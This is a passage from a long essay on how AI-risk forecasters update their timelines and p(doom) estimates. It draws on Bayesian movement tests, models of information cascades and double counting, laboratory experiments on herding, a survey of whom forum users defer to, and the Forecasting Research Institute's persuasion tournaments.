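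The same mathematics can be used to estimate how often p(doom) should change. In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, Thomas Kwa imagines a person who starts at 50% and moves one percentage point at a time until she is certain. Each step adds 0.0001 to her movement and her initial uncertainty is 0.25, so she should expect about 2,500 steps. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, that is four or five steps a week. Kwa expects fewer, partly because some evidence comes in large lumps, but he still thinks it reasonable to move by a point in many weeks. A researcher who has said "10%" for three years is probably not keeping track of the evidence.

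The test would be difficult to apply to the shift of 2022 and 2023 because it needs probabilities for a fixed event, such as AGI by 2040, and most of the records are median years. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if you know only someone's average forecast of a quantity, and nothing about how uncertain she was, no sequence of forecasts is too erratic to be rational. Medians have the same problem, so the AI Impacts dates of 2060, 2047 and 2042 can't show that anybody overreacted. The test also has to follow the same people over time, which those surveys didn't do.

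A single person's record would rarely be enough to show that she is irrational. If she starts at 10%, her initial uncertainty is 0.09, and by the economists' bounds her movement must pass 1.64 before they can call her irrational with 95% confidence. She would have to swing between 10% and 30% about forty times to reach that. For a group, the economists recommend a total movement of at least 3, which would take twelve years for a hundred researchers who each moved by five points a year.

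Moods would also interfere. Carlsmith says that on some days he can't see how AI could go well, and on others the whole argument for doom sounds oddly specific. Grace suggested to him that people can only hold part of the evidence in mind at a time, so their estimate depends on which part. If a researcher reported her p(doom) monthly and such moods typically shifted it by five points either way, they would add about 0.06 to her movement every year. In a year and a half, that would add up to 0.09, the total movement someone at 10% should expect in a lifetime.

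Forecasters of geopolitical events also find out within months or years whether they were right. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, notes that long-term questions about AI give forecasters few chances to check their predictions and improve. The test can still be run on unresolved questions, because movement and the fall in uncertainty must match on average between any two dates. But it needs many separate pieces of news. Someone who goes from 10% to 25% after a release has become less certain, so she scores as moving too much. So does everyone else below 50% who reads the release the same way. This doesn't show that they overreacted, since the release may simply have been bad news. If a thousand researchers all revised their estimates because of GPT-4, their revisions would give the test little more than one observation. Augenblick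 and Rabin allowed for this problem in their own data by treating forecasts of the same event as related.

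## Herding and information cascades in theory and in the laboratory

Researchers who tried GPT-4 could also see how their colleagues reacted to it. Learning from colleagues this way can lead a group to a conclusion that its members' combined evidence contradicts, even if everyone reasons correctly.

In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) describes 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants. Everyone starts out believing there is a 51% chance that restaurant A is the better one. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of them favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A arrives first and goes in. The second person infers that the first person's tip favoured A. It cancels her own, so she falls back on the 51% and also chooses A. She would have chosen A whatever her tip, so the third person learns nothing from her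 choice and is in the same position as she was. All 100 people end up at A, although the tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

### A cascade, one person at a time

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) presents another model, without the initial preference for A. Suppose Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev and Eva are each deciding whether to leave their jobs to work on AI safety, which they think is worthwhile only if AGI is near. At first they consider "near" and "far" equally likely. Each studies the question alone and has a two-in-three chance of getting the right answer. They then decide one after another, and each can see what the earlier people did but not what they found.

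Ana's study suggests that AGI is near. A result that is right two times in three doubles the odds, so she puts them at 2 to 1 and changes jobs. Ben's study agrees with hers, which makes the odds 4 to 1, and he changes jobs too. (If his study had disagreed, the two results would have cancelled out. Assume that anyone in that position follows their own study.)

Chloe's study suggests that AGI is far. She can tell from Ana's and Ben's decisions that both their studies suggested it is near, so the odds in favor of "near" are 4 to 1 before she counts her own result and 2 to 1 afterwards. She therefore changes jobs, as she would have if her study had agreed with theirs, so Dev learns nothing from her decision. He starts from the same 4 to 1 odds, so he changes jobs whatever his study suggests, and so does everyone after him, a pattern called an information cascade.

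The first two studies are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. Otherwise they cancel out, and the third person starts afresh. The chance that ten people decide without starting a cascade is below 2%. The share of cascades that are wrong is:

(1/9) / (4/9 + 1/9) = 1/5

Bikhchandani and his co-authors assume instead that someone with evenly balanced evidence tosses a coin. Two in seven cascades are then wrong by their formula, because a coin toss may have decided Ben's job change.

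If 21 researchers did equally reliable studies, wrote down their answers before hearing anyone else's and took a majority vote, the majority would be wrong only 5.6% of the time. If the same 21 people decided in turn, nearly all of them would follow a cascade that is wrong 20% of the time. A vote among five independent judges would do about as well as that cascade. The remaining studies are wasted, although everyone did the work and chose sensibly. Chloe's decision was the best one for her, but Dev would have learned more if Chloe had followed her own study. Banerjee calls this harm to later people a herd externality.

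The group does even worse if everyone knows that Ana is right a little more often than the others. Ben should then follow her even when his own study disagrees, and so should everyone else. The group then depends on her study alone and is right only about two times in three. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) call people like Ana "fashion leaders" in their survey of the theory, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*. They mention that judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept the junior judges from following the senior ones.

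A public announcement can have the same effect as a fashion leader. Suppose that before anyone decides, all five see a product demonstration that is slightly more reliable than one private study. Ana follows the demonstration whatever her study suggests, and so does everyone after her. Each person has more information than before, but the group is right less often because everyone relies on the demonstration instead of their separate studies. A highly reliable demonstration would still help, since everyone who followed it would usually be right.

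### Why cascades break easily

Dev knows that the people who joined after Ben would have joined whatever their own evidence showed. So to him, 500 people joining the field is no better evidence that AGI is near than two people joining, because the cascade depends on the same two studies however long it lasts.

Suppose someone now publishes a test that is as reliable as one private study and suggests that AGI is far away. The odds of "near" fall from 4:1 to 2:1. The next person whose own study suggests "far" is then at even odds and follows their own study. Decisions reveal what people know again, and the field could soon reverse. In the version with coin tosses, even a test slightly less reliable than one private study can break the cascade. By contrast, Bikhchandani and colleagues note that when people conform because others punish those who don't, the behaviour usually becomes harder to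 change as more people adopt it.

A little public news can prevent many lasting mistakes. In one example, private information is right three times in four, and without public news the thousandth person has an 81% chance of being in a correct cascade. That chance rises to 86% if the public receives an average of one equally reliable piece of news per thousand people, and to 98% if it receives ten.

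AI companies and independent testers have published a great deal of evidence about AI's abilities since 2022. If a mistaken belief about the speed of progress had rested only on a cascade, this evidence would probably have corrected it. The evidence is less informative about whether advanced AI would cause a catastrophe, so a cascade about that question could last longer.

### Why stated probabilities are different

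The researchers lose information in this example because changing jobs is a yes-or-no decision, which reveals much less about a person's evidence than a stated probability does. Suppose they announce probabilities instead. Ana says there is a 67% chance that AGI is near, and Ben says 80%. Chloe's study indicates that AGI is far, so she says 67%. Dev can infer her result from the drop and add his own evidence to hers. The 21st person can use all 21 studies and will be right as often as the majority vote.

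Bikhchandani and his co-authors cite a proof by the economist In Ho Lee that people generally converge on the right action when they can choose from a continuous range. Strict cascades require options coarse enough that people with quite different beliefs choose the same one.

Rounding the probabilities doesn't matter much here. If the researchers round to the nearest 10%, a cascade can start only once one answer leads by six studies. The next person will then say "100%" (or "0%") whatever her own study suggests. The odds in favor of the leading answer are 64 to 1 at that point, so only one such cascade in 65 would be wrong.

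The strict cascade model therefore fits decisions such as whether to sign one of the 2023 open letters or move into AI safety, but it doesn't explain well why someone would change their median forecast from 2050 to 2040. It also assumes that people can't see one another's evidence, whereas safety researchers often publish their reasons.

Confident mistakes are also hard to explain as rational herding. Eyster and Rabin (2010) prove that a rational person who starts at even odds has at most a 1 in 99 chance of becoming at least 99% sure of a false answer, however she gets her information. A rational group can often follow a wrong cascade, but its members should know that their evidence is weak.

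### Counting the same evidence several times

Eyster and Rabin propose a different model, in which people learn from other people's estimates but mistake them for independent judgments, forgetting that those people have also been listening to one another. This kind of herding can happen even when everyone announces an exact probability.

Suppose the five researchers state the probability that AGI is near, and Ana and Ben find evidence for it while the other three find evidence against it. The evidence is as strong as before, so each study doubles or halves the odds.

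| | What their own study suggests | Estimate if they make the mistake | Correct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Near | 67% | 67% |
| Ben | Near | 80% | 80% |
| Chloe | Far | 80% | 67% |
| Dev | Far | 94% | 50% |
| Eva | Far | 99.6% | 33% |

Ben reasons correctly because he has heard only Ana, who based her estimate on her own evidence alone. Chloe treats Ana's odds of 2 to 1 and Ben's odds of 4 to 1 as separate evidence. She multiplies them to get 8 to 1, then halves this because of her own study. But Ben's estimate already included Ana's evidence, so Chloe has counted Ana's evidence twice. Dev counts it four times and Eva eight times. By the end, most of the evidence suggests that AGI is far away, but everyone after Ana is at least 80% sure that it is near.

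The second person counts Ana's evidence once, and each later person counts it twice as many times as the person before, so the tenth person counts it 256 times. Only extremely strong evidence from later speakers is likely to correct an early mistake.

Eyster and Rabin simulated a version in which each piece of evidence could range from nearly worthless to nearly conclusive. Among tenth speakers, 11% of those making this mistake put the probability of the truth at 5% or less, compared with 0.2% of rational speakers. Eyster and Rabin also showed that naive estimates almost always end up at complete certainty, whether right or wrong. Sánchez Peña (2026), in *E-comment on “Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings”*, found a gap in their proof and filled it without changing the result.

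In another version, three people repeatedly take turns giving their estimates, and each gets new evidence every time. Any one of them would eventually learn the truth by ignoring the other two. But if they listen without allowing for what the others have already heard, they count old evidence again and can all become more and more certain of something false, even as new evidence keeps arriving. This version is closer to the situation of a small group of forecasters who revise their timelines every few months and discuss them with one another.

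In the table, Eva needs only Dev's estimate and her own study, as long as Dev has reasoned correctly, because his estimate already contains what the first three people found. Suppose instead that Ben and Chloe each heard Ana's estimate but not each other's. Ana says 2 to 1, and Ben and Chloe both say 4 to 1. Dev should multiply Ben's odds by Chloe's, which gives 16 to 1, and then divide by Ana's, because both include her evidence. The result is 8 to 1. If Ana had given higher odds and Ben and Chloe had still said 4 to 1, Dev's answer should have been lower, because Ben and Chloe would have added less evidence of their own. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) say that rational people should imitate one another only to a limited extent, and should often do the opposite, because much of the information in a group's behaviour is redundant. They consider it unrealistic to expect people to allow fully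 for this redundancy.

Most safety researchers did not become nearly certain about AGI and doom in 2022 and 2023, as they soon would have if they had made this mistake to the full extent. A milder version, in which people partly allow for what others have heard, is more plausible. For example, someone might read a striking benchmark result, three posts discussing it and a revised forecast based on those posts. She would know that they overlap but still treat them as somewhat more evidence than they were.

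### Cascades in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the strict cascade model with students and two urns. One urn contained two balls marked *a* for each ball marked *b*, and the other had the opposite mixture, so a single ball indicated the right urn two times in three, as the studies did in the example above. The experimenters secretly chose an urn. In turn, each student saw one ball privately and announced which urn they thought it came from, earning money if they were right. When the early announcements made it rational for students to ignore their own ball, cascades formed about seven times in ten.

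Later experiments found that people often trust their own information more than they should. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined data from 13 experiments. When people would have earned more by following others, most of them didn't. On average, they contradicted their own information only when the odds against it were greater than 2 to 1, although a rational person would do so as soon as the odds were worse than even.

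Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, thought that Weizsäcker's method exaggerated the mistake. Weizsäcker had used the experiments' results, which varied by chance, to estimate how reliable people's private information was. The three economists instead used the true reliability, which the participants had been told. They also assembled a slightly different set of 13 experiments, with 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people.

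| | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one's own information was wrong before people abandoned it half the time | 68% | 61% |
| Share of correct choices when following others paid | 44% | 60% |

The newer analysis still finds that people rely too much on their own information. They chose correctly 92% of the time when they should have followed it, compared with 60% when they should have followed others. But the mistake cost them relatively little. When they should have followed others, they earned 87% of what the best choices would have earned them, compared with 93% when they should have followed their own information.

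The odds against Chloe's own study were exactly 2 to 1, close to the point at which Weizsäcker's average participant started following others. If she had refused to follow Ana and Ben, she would probably have been wrong, but she would have told everyone else what she had found. A few stubborn people can therefore make a group more accurate. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe the same benefit from slightly overconfident people, who follow their own evidence when others would toss a coin.

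These experiments don't necessarily contradict the idea that people count other people's evidence too often, because someone can give others too little weight overall and still divide that weight badly among them. For example, a researcher might trust her own study too much and also treat ten colleagues who read the same report as ten separate sources. Eyster and Rabin argue that the second mistake matters more for whether a group eventually reaches the truth, and that experimenters have paid too much attention to the first.

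The urn experiments also leave out much of what might make a safety researcher conform. Students who disagree with strangers about an urn risk only a small payment, but in a small professional field, agreement can bring rewards such as invitations and jobs. Results from students paid only for accuracy may therefore understate the pressure to conform. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the basic experiment, added a version that rewarded people for conforming to the group, and observed substantial cascades.

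### Double counting and narrower disagreement

Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann tested double counting more directly in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019). Participants estimated an unknown number using readings from four computers. Some participants saw all four readings. Others saw the first reading and three reports, each the average of the first reading and one of the others. The experimenters explained how they had produced the reports, so participants could work out the original readings.

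Suppose the first computer gives 200 and the other three give 100 each, for an average of 125. The second group of participants would instead see 200, 150, 150 and 150, which average 162.5. Averaging these numbers gives the first computer 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%. Many participants made roughly this mistake, although others corrected for the overlap completely. People did better when the experimenters simplified the problem or drew their attention to the overlap. The main difficulty therefore seems to be noticing the overlap, since some people can correct for it once they see it.

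A reader of AI forecasts has a harder task because she doesn't know how much weight each forecaster gave to shared evidence. If three forecasters each combine METR's latest measurement with their own impressions, averaging their dates may give the measurement too much influence, even if she has read it carefully herself.

People who learn from one another can become surer without becoming more accurate. Jan Lorenz and colleagues tested this in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011). They asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, on subjects such as the length of a border and the number of crimes in a year. The students worked in groups of twelve, answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between answers they saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates or nothing.

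When students saw other people's estimates, their own moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's average did not reliably become more accurate. The truth was also more likely to end up near the edge of the group's range or outside it. Suppose a border is 740 kilometres long and estimates of its length run from 400 to 1,000 kilometres. If the estimates narrow to between 500 and 700, an outsider who relies on that range will rule out the right answer.

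Social influence can also make a group's estimates more accurate. In *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola reported an online experiment in which 1,360 people answered estimation questions in groups of 40. In some groups, each person could see the answers of four others, and everyone was equally visible. The average answer in these groups became more accurate as people revised their answers.

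The group's average improved because people who started close to the truth tended to revise less than people who started far from it. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people estimate 100, 130 and 160, which average 130. If only the third person revises, moving halfway towards the average, to 145, the new average is 125. If only the person who said 100 had moved halfway, the average would have risen to 135.

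In other groups, everyone could see one central person's estimate. The average moved towards that estimate, so whether it became more accurate depended on what that person believed. The results from Becker and his co-authors qualify the Zurich study's warning, since they suggest that influence among equals can be useful. But the benefit depends on accurate people revising their estimates less than others do. People who know how long a border is are usually confident in their answer. Nobody has had repeated practice at predicting AGI, so the forecasters who revise least may be the most stubborn rather than the most accurate.

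### When people hide what they think

All of these experiments measure what people believe after hearing from others, but people may also keep their beliefs to themselves. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argues that the same pressure distorts the knowledge people share, and that it can hide widespread disagreement until public opinion suddenly changes. He applies this argument to the fall of communism in eastern Europe in 1989, which surprised even many people who had opposed the regimes.

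Social psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for a related mistake. Each person privately doubts something but stays quiet, and assumes from the others' silence that they have no doubts. In a 1968 experiment, Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room while people were filling in a questionnaire. Of the participants who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When two actors sat in the room and ignored it, only 10% of participants reported it. When three real participants sat together, someone reported it in just 38% of the groups, even though nobody had told them to stay calm.

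Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, used this experiment in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He argued that a fire alarm is useful partly because it makes leaving the building socially acceptable. People may already have seen smoke, but after the alarm rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for getting up. He predicted that AGI would have no such alarm. There might be plenty of signs, but no event would make it socially acceptable for everyone to say that AGI could be near, and many experts would keep saying it was decades away until very late.

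ChatGPT partly served as an alarm. Journalists, politicians and relatives had now seen a capable language model for themselves, so a researcher who mentioned short timelines at work no longer had to begin by persuading people that the subject was serious. But ChatGPT didn't establish that AGI was near, and many people who used it concluded that AGI was still far away. Yudkowsky was right that no single event would produce agreement about AGI, but he may have underestimated how much a popular product could change what people felt able to say.

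A small change in that feeling can have a large effect. Suppose ten researchers all privately think AGI will probably arrive within fifteen years. The boldest will say so publicly once one other person has, the next once two others have, and so on up to the most cautious, who would need to hear ten others. Nobody speaks, because everyone is waiting for someone else. A new release then makes each of them slightly braver, so that each needs to hear one person fewer. The boldest now speaks without waiting, the second speaks after hearing the first, the third after hearing those two, and so on until all ten have said publicly what they already believed.

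The result depends heavily on small differences between people. If the second boldest researcher had needed to hear two people after the release instead of one, only the boldest would have spoken. Two fields with nearly identical private beliefs could therefore differ completely in what their researchers say publicly. The number of researchers who publicly expect AGI soon may reflect their willingness to speak more than their beliefs.

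Some evidence suggests that safety researchers held back in this way. For example, one admitted giving people uncharacteristically low numbers before ChatGPT. But holding back can't explain the whole shift in timelines. Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys didn't have to defend their answers in public, and their date for high-level machine intelligence still moved thirteen years closer. Metaculus users, whom the site scores on accuracy, had moved their forecasts a long way before ChatGPT came out.

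Greater candour can also cause real changes of mind. Suppose a researcher's own reasoning leads her to expect AGI in 2035, but she thinks most of her colleagues expect it in 2065. She gives their view the same weight as her own and settles on 2050. After a popular AI release, her colleagues start to speak freely, and she discovers that they had privately expected it in 2037. She now settles on 2036. Her all-things-considered estimate has moved fourteen years, although her independent impression hasn't changed and she has learned only what her colleagues think.

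## Who defers to whom, and what debate changes

In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong answered a survey about whose views on AI timelines they deferred to. The organisers asked each person to rank the three sources they deferred to most. Respondents could also name themselves if they relied on their own independent impression.

Respondents most often named their own view and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as any other answer. The next most common answers were Daniel Kokotajlo, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy. Everyone else was well behind. When the organisers gave three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, the order changed a little but the overall pattern stayed the same.

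The views of these five people are not all independent. The organisers put Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky in one cluster, along with Cotra's Bio Anchors report, because they thought such views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. They grouped Yudkowsky with MIRI and gave Kokotajlo his own cluster. Some of the most trusted people also defer to others. In 2026, for example, Kokotajlo based part of his forecast on Lifland's and Greenblatt's views.

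When many people rely on one forecaster, a single revision can shift a whole community's estimates. Cotra's move from 2050 to 2040 became public two months before the survey. Suppose a researcher whose own median is 2045 gives it 70% of the weight and Cotra's median 30%. The researcher's combined estimate moves from mid-2046 to mid-2043 without the researcher learning anything new about AI. If fifty other people use the same weights, all fifty-one timelines shorten by three years, partly because Cotra found an error in her own calculations.

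The survey can't show how often this happened. Anyone on the two forums could answer, so the respondents may not have been typical forum users, let alone typical safety researchers. They also ranked their sources without saying how much weight they gave each one. Someone who put herself first and Cotra second might have given Cotra almost no weight or nearly half.

The number of people who reported relying on their own view is probably too high. One commenter suspected that people with independent views were more eager to respond, because having such views is considered cool. Another thought that even anonymous respondents might not want to admit to themselves that they had no independent views, and suggested retitling the results "Who do people claim to defer to?"

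One forum user thought they had probably claimed an independent view, and had been too eager to do so. Their view actually consisted of confusion, some disagreements with other people's methods, and intuitions picked up from the people around them. Cotra's forecast of 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's of five to seven years had strongly affected it, though the user would have given both forecasts less weight if seeing them for the first time.

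Few people deferred to the forecasting platform Metaculus or the AI Impacts surveys, which surprised one commenter. The commenter concluded that someone who talked to many people about timelines could shift the community's beliefs more than the commenter had thought. If so, private conversations may have done more than published averages to spread shorter timelines.

### Saying whom you defer to

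Sam Clarke, who helped run the survey, explained its purpose in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* (2022). He suspected that few people who quoted timelines had worked them out themselves. If people treated each other's figures as independent, the community could come to believe it had largely settled the question even though all its knowledge came from the same ten or so people. Groups of friends might also converge on a date for no good reason. Clarke thought discussions of p(doom) had the same problem.

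Clarke suggested that people say whom they defer to and how, instead of just saying "median 2040". For example, someone might say that she spent half an hour putting her own numbers into Bio Anchors and got 2030, but doesn't know whether she accepts all its assumptions. Someone else might say that she has no view of her own and doesn't know whom to trust. Clarke also wanted people to ask others how they had arrived at their dates.

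A commenter on the post had tried in 2018 to find out why more than a dozen people were saying that AI was about to reach some new level of ability. They said that many smart people they trusted were saying so. The commenter spoke to a couple of those trusted people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The prediction came true about a year later, so deferring to Hassabis had worked, but anyone who counted the dozen as independent sources would have been far too confident.

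Clarke's proposal assumes that people know when they are deferring, which another commenter doubted. When someone gives technical reasons for an AI timeline, listeners may think the reasons convinced them when they were just trusting the speaker. Listeners have also usually heard a filtered set of reasons. They may have sought out someone known for short timelines, who may not mention the counterarguments.

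Clarke replied that being convinced by someone's argument doesn't count as deference. This distinction is sensible but hard to apply to oneself. Suppose a researcher hears that training budgets will keep growing tenfold every few years, can't check this, and shortens her timeline. She has engaged with an argument but taken its main premise on trust. If ten of her colleagues do the same, they will all sincerely report their impressions as independent, even though they all rely on one person's guess about budgets.

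People can also give an opinion too little weight because of who holds it. Another commenter gave the example of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who is sceptical that current methods will lead to AGI. If nobody in AI safety takes Marcus seriously, his doubts might make people even more confident that AGI is near. This would also be social influence, but researchers would not detect it if they surveyed people only about whom they defer to.

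Some forecasters still try to keep their own view separate from an estimate that allows for other people's opinions. Hinton gave p(doom) figures with and without other people's views. In a more recent forum discussion, a commenter put the chance of AI fully automating AI research within five years at 50%, and said they usually published figures close to their own view to avoid "deference cascades". Allowing for other people's opinions made this person's median somewhat later but also raised their probability of very early dates, because others disagreed in both directions. They said the two were hard to separate fully, since even their own view came from talking to many people.

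### The Persuasion Tournament

If safety researchers readily defer to one another, they might also change their estimates when they meet capable people who disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and other threats. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded people for accurate predictions and for explanations that made other people's predictions more accurate, which gave participants a reason to share their best arguments and listen to everyone else's.

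When the tournament closed, the two groups were still far apart on AI:

| Median estimate, by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts considered extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the published account of the tournament, reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. It suggests that people mostly looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, because nobody could check a forecast for 2100 and embarrass them if it was wrong. The people most worried about AI gave particularly extreme long-range forecasts, but their short-range forecasts were not extreme.

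The same people also overestimated how worried the others were about AI in the long run. This could raise estimates even if everybody tries to be modest. Suppose a researcher's own estimate is 20% and she believes other experts say 30%. She splits the difference at 25%. If the other experts actually say 10%, she should have settled on 15%.

Critics thought the tournament wasn't a fair test of persuasion. Scott Alexander (2023), in *The Extinction Tournament*, suggested that many participants hadn't really encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions wasn't enough to absorb them. One participant said they hadn't noticed anyone with substantial machine learning expertise. Others said that discussion had dwindled, or that their team-mates were a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Friends and colleagues are much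 better placed to influence someone than anonymous team-mates are.

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's short-term questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. According to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, language models did much better than expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, whereas the experts had expected AI to win a gold medal in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035.

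The superforecasters would have been more accurate about AI progress if they had moved their forecasts towards the experts' in 2022. It is much less clear whether they should also have moved on extinction, because someone can be wrong about how soon AI will solve olympiad problems and still be right that it is very unlikely to kill everyone.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a smaller and more intensive project in April and May 2023, just after GPT-4's release. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents investigate together why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well, and the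 organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read background material recommended by Open Philanthropy staff, and most of them attended question sessions with experts on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views, then tried to think of cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates.

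At the beginning and end, everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned group, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
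| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The concerned group's median risk estimate started at 250 times the sceptics' and ended at about 170 times. The debate contributed little to this modest convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and nobody in the group raised theirs. Three of the six mentioned how governments and the public had responded to AI. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because public attitudes had changed and leading figures had signed a statement about the risk.

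That participant treated the signers' alarm as good news, because it made a slowdown more likely. Deferring to the signers would have left the participant either more worried or as worried as before.

Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, and one gave no reason. The third had shifted some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that wouldn't count as one, which lowers the estimate without implying a better future.

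These results also partly fill a gap in the evidence on p(doom). The surveys of safety researchers were one-offs, but this project asked the same people twice during the spring when concern was supposedly rising. None of the eleven concerned participants gave a higher estimate at the end. However, they first answered after GPT-4 came out, so they may already have raised their estimates in response to it. They also spent two months debating sceptics, unlike most safety researchers, so their answers may not reflect how views changed in the wider field.

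Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the groups continued to disagree. In a survey at the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and each group described the other's arguments much as the other group did. Most participants were satisfied with the opposing group, but three concerned participants and one sceptic were not. Some still thought the other side had misunderstood them, and people can summarise an argument accurately without seeing why others find it convincing.

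The two groups also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the sceptics thought such AI would take far longer to become dangerous, if it ever did. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Shortening everyone's timelines for powerful AI by a decade would therefore do little to bring their risk estimates for 2100 together.

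Rosenberg and colleagues later published their findings in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). Their participants were not unusually stubborn for such a project. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of scholars who had taken part in such collaborations, found that about 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

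### Whose change of mind would matter

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising. The organisers then ranked these by how much each participant could expect to learn from the answer. An alarming event scores low on this measure if people are almost certain it won't happen. For example, if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, the median sceptic's risk estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. But the median sceptic gave this only a 0.25% chance, so it wasn't one of the group's best cruxes.

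The most informative question for each group about the years to 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five well-known alignment researchers, including Christiano, would say their estimate of the risk had halved. (Alignment is the work of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend.) For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more.

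| What happens by 2030 | Concerned group's median estimate | Sceptics' median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Three of the five alignment researchers halve their estimates | 6% | 0.10% |
| They don't | 32% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster says 5% or more | 28% | 1% |
| The median superforecaster says less than 5% | 17% | 0.02% |

Participants gave the estimates for the events happening, and the organisers calculated the others. The median sceptic would ignore the alignment researchers, but would become ten times as worried if superforecasters became ten times as worried. The concerned group would give some weight to the superforecasters, but considerably more to the alignment researchers.

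The comparison is lopsided, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that people defer within their own group. The sceptics had to imagine alignment researchers becoming less worried, and someone already at 0.1% has little reason to change their estimate on hearing that. It would have been fairer to ask how they would respond if alignment researchers who now give low estimates became alarmed. Still, the median sceptic would have halved their estimate if investment in AI collapsed, so 0.1% wasn't too low to fall. The sceptics apparently just didn't find the researchers' opinions informative.

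It is also unclear whether these answers describe deference. In its summary of the project, the Forecasting Research Institute says participants may want to agree with their peers, but considers it more likely that they would treat their peers' change of mind as a sign that something surprising had come to light. For example, a participant might expect three alignment researchers to halve their estimates only if someone had made a breakthrough in alignment. She would then hear about the breakthrough too, and could lower her own estimate without giving any weight to theirs. The concerned group did say that a widely accepted theoretical solution to alignment would lower their median to 2%.

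People would learn little from the answers to even the best of these questions. Learning the answer to the question about alignment researchers would give the median concerned participant 2.4% of the information they would get from learning for certain whether the catastrophe happens. The equivalent figure for the sceptics and the superforecasters was 1.2%. Most participants had also spent no more than ten minutes on each question, and imagining how one would react in 2030 is a poor guide to how one will actually react.

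### Deferring to friends and arguing with opponents

The forum users in the deference survey said they relied on other people's estimates, while participants in the debates hardly changed their views. This may be partly because the survey was about timelines and the debates were mainly about extinction. It is easy to adopt a date from someone who has built a detailed model, but an estimate of p(doom) depends more on judgments such as how much to trust theoretical arguments, which was one of the deepest disagreements between the sceptics and the concerned group.

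The organisers' selection criteria also favoured people who wouldn't change their minds. To qualify as a sceptic in the 2023 project, a person must have put the risk of AI extinction below 1% in the 2022 tournament, which excluded anyone the experts had persuaded to go above that level. The organisers did this because they wanted to study strong disagreement, but a group chosen this way can't show how easily an ordinary researcher changes her mind.

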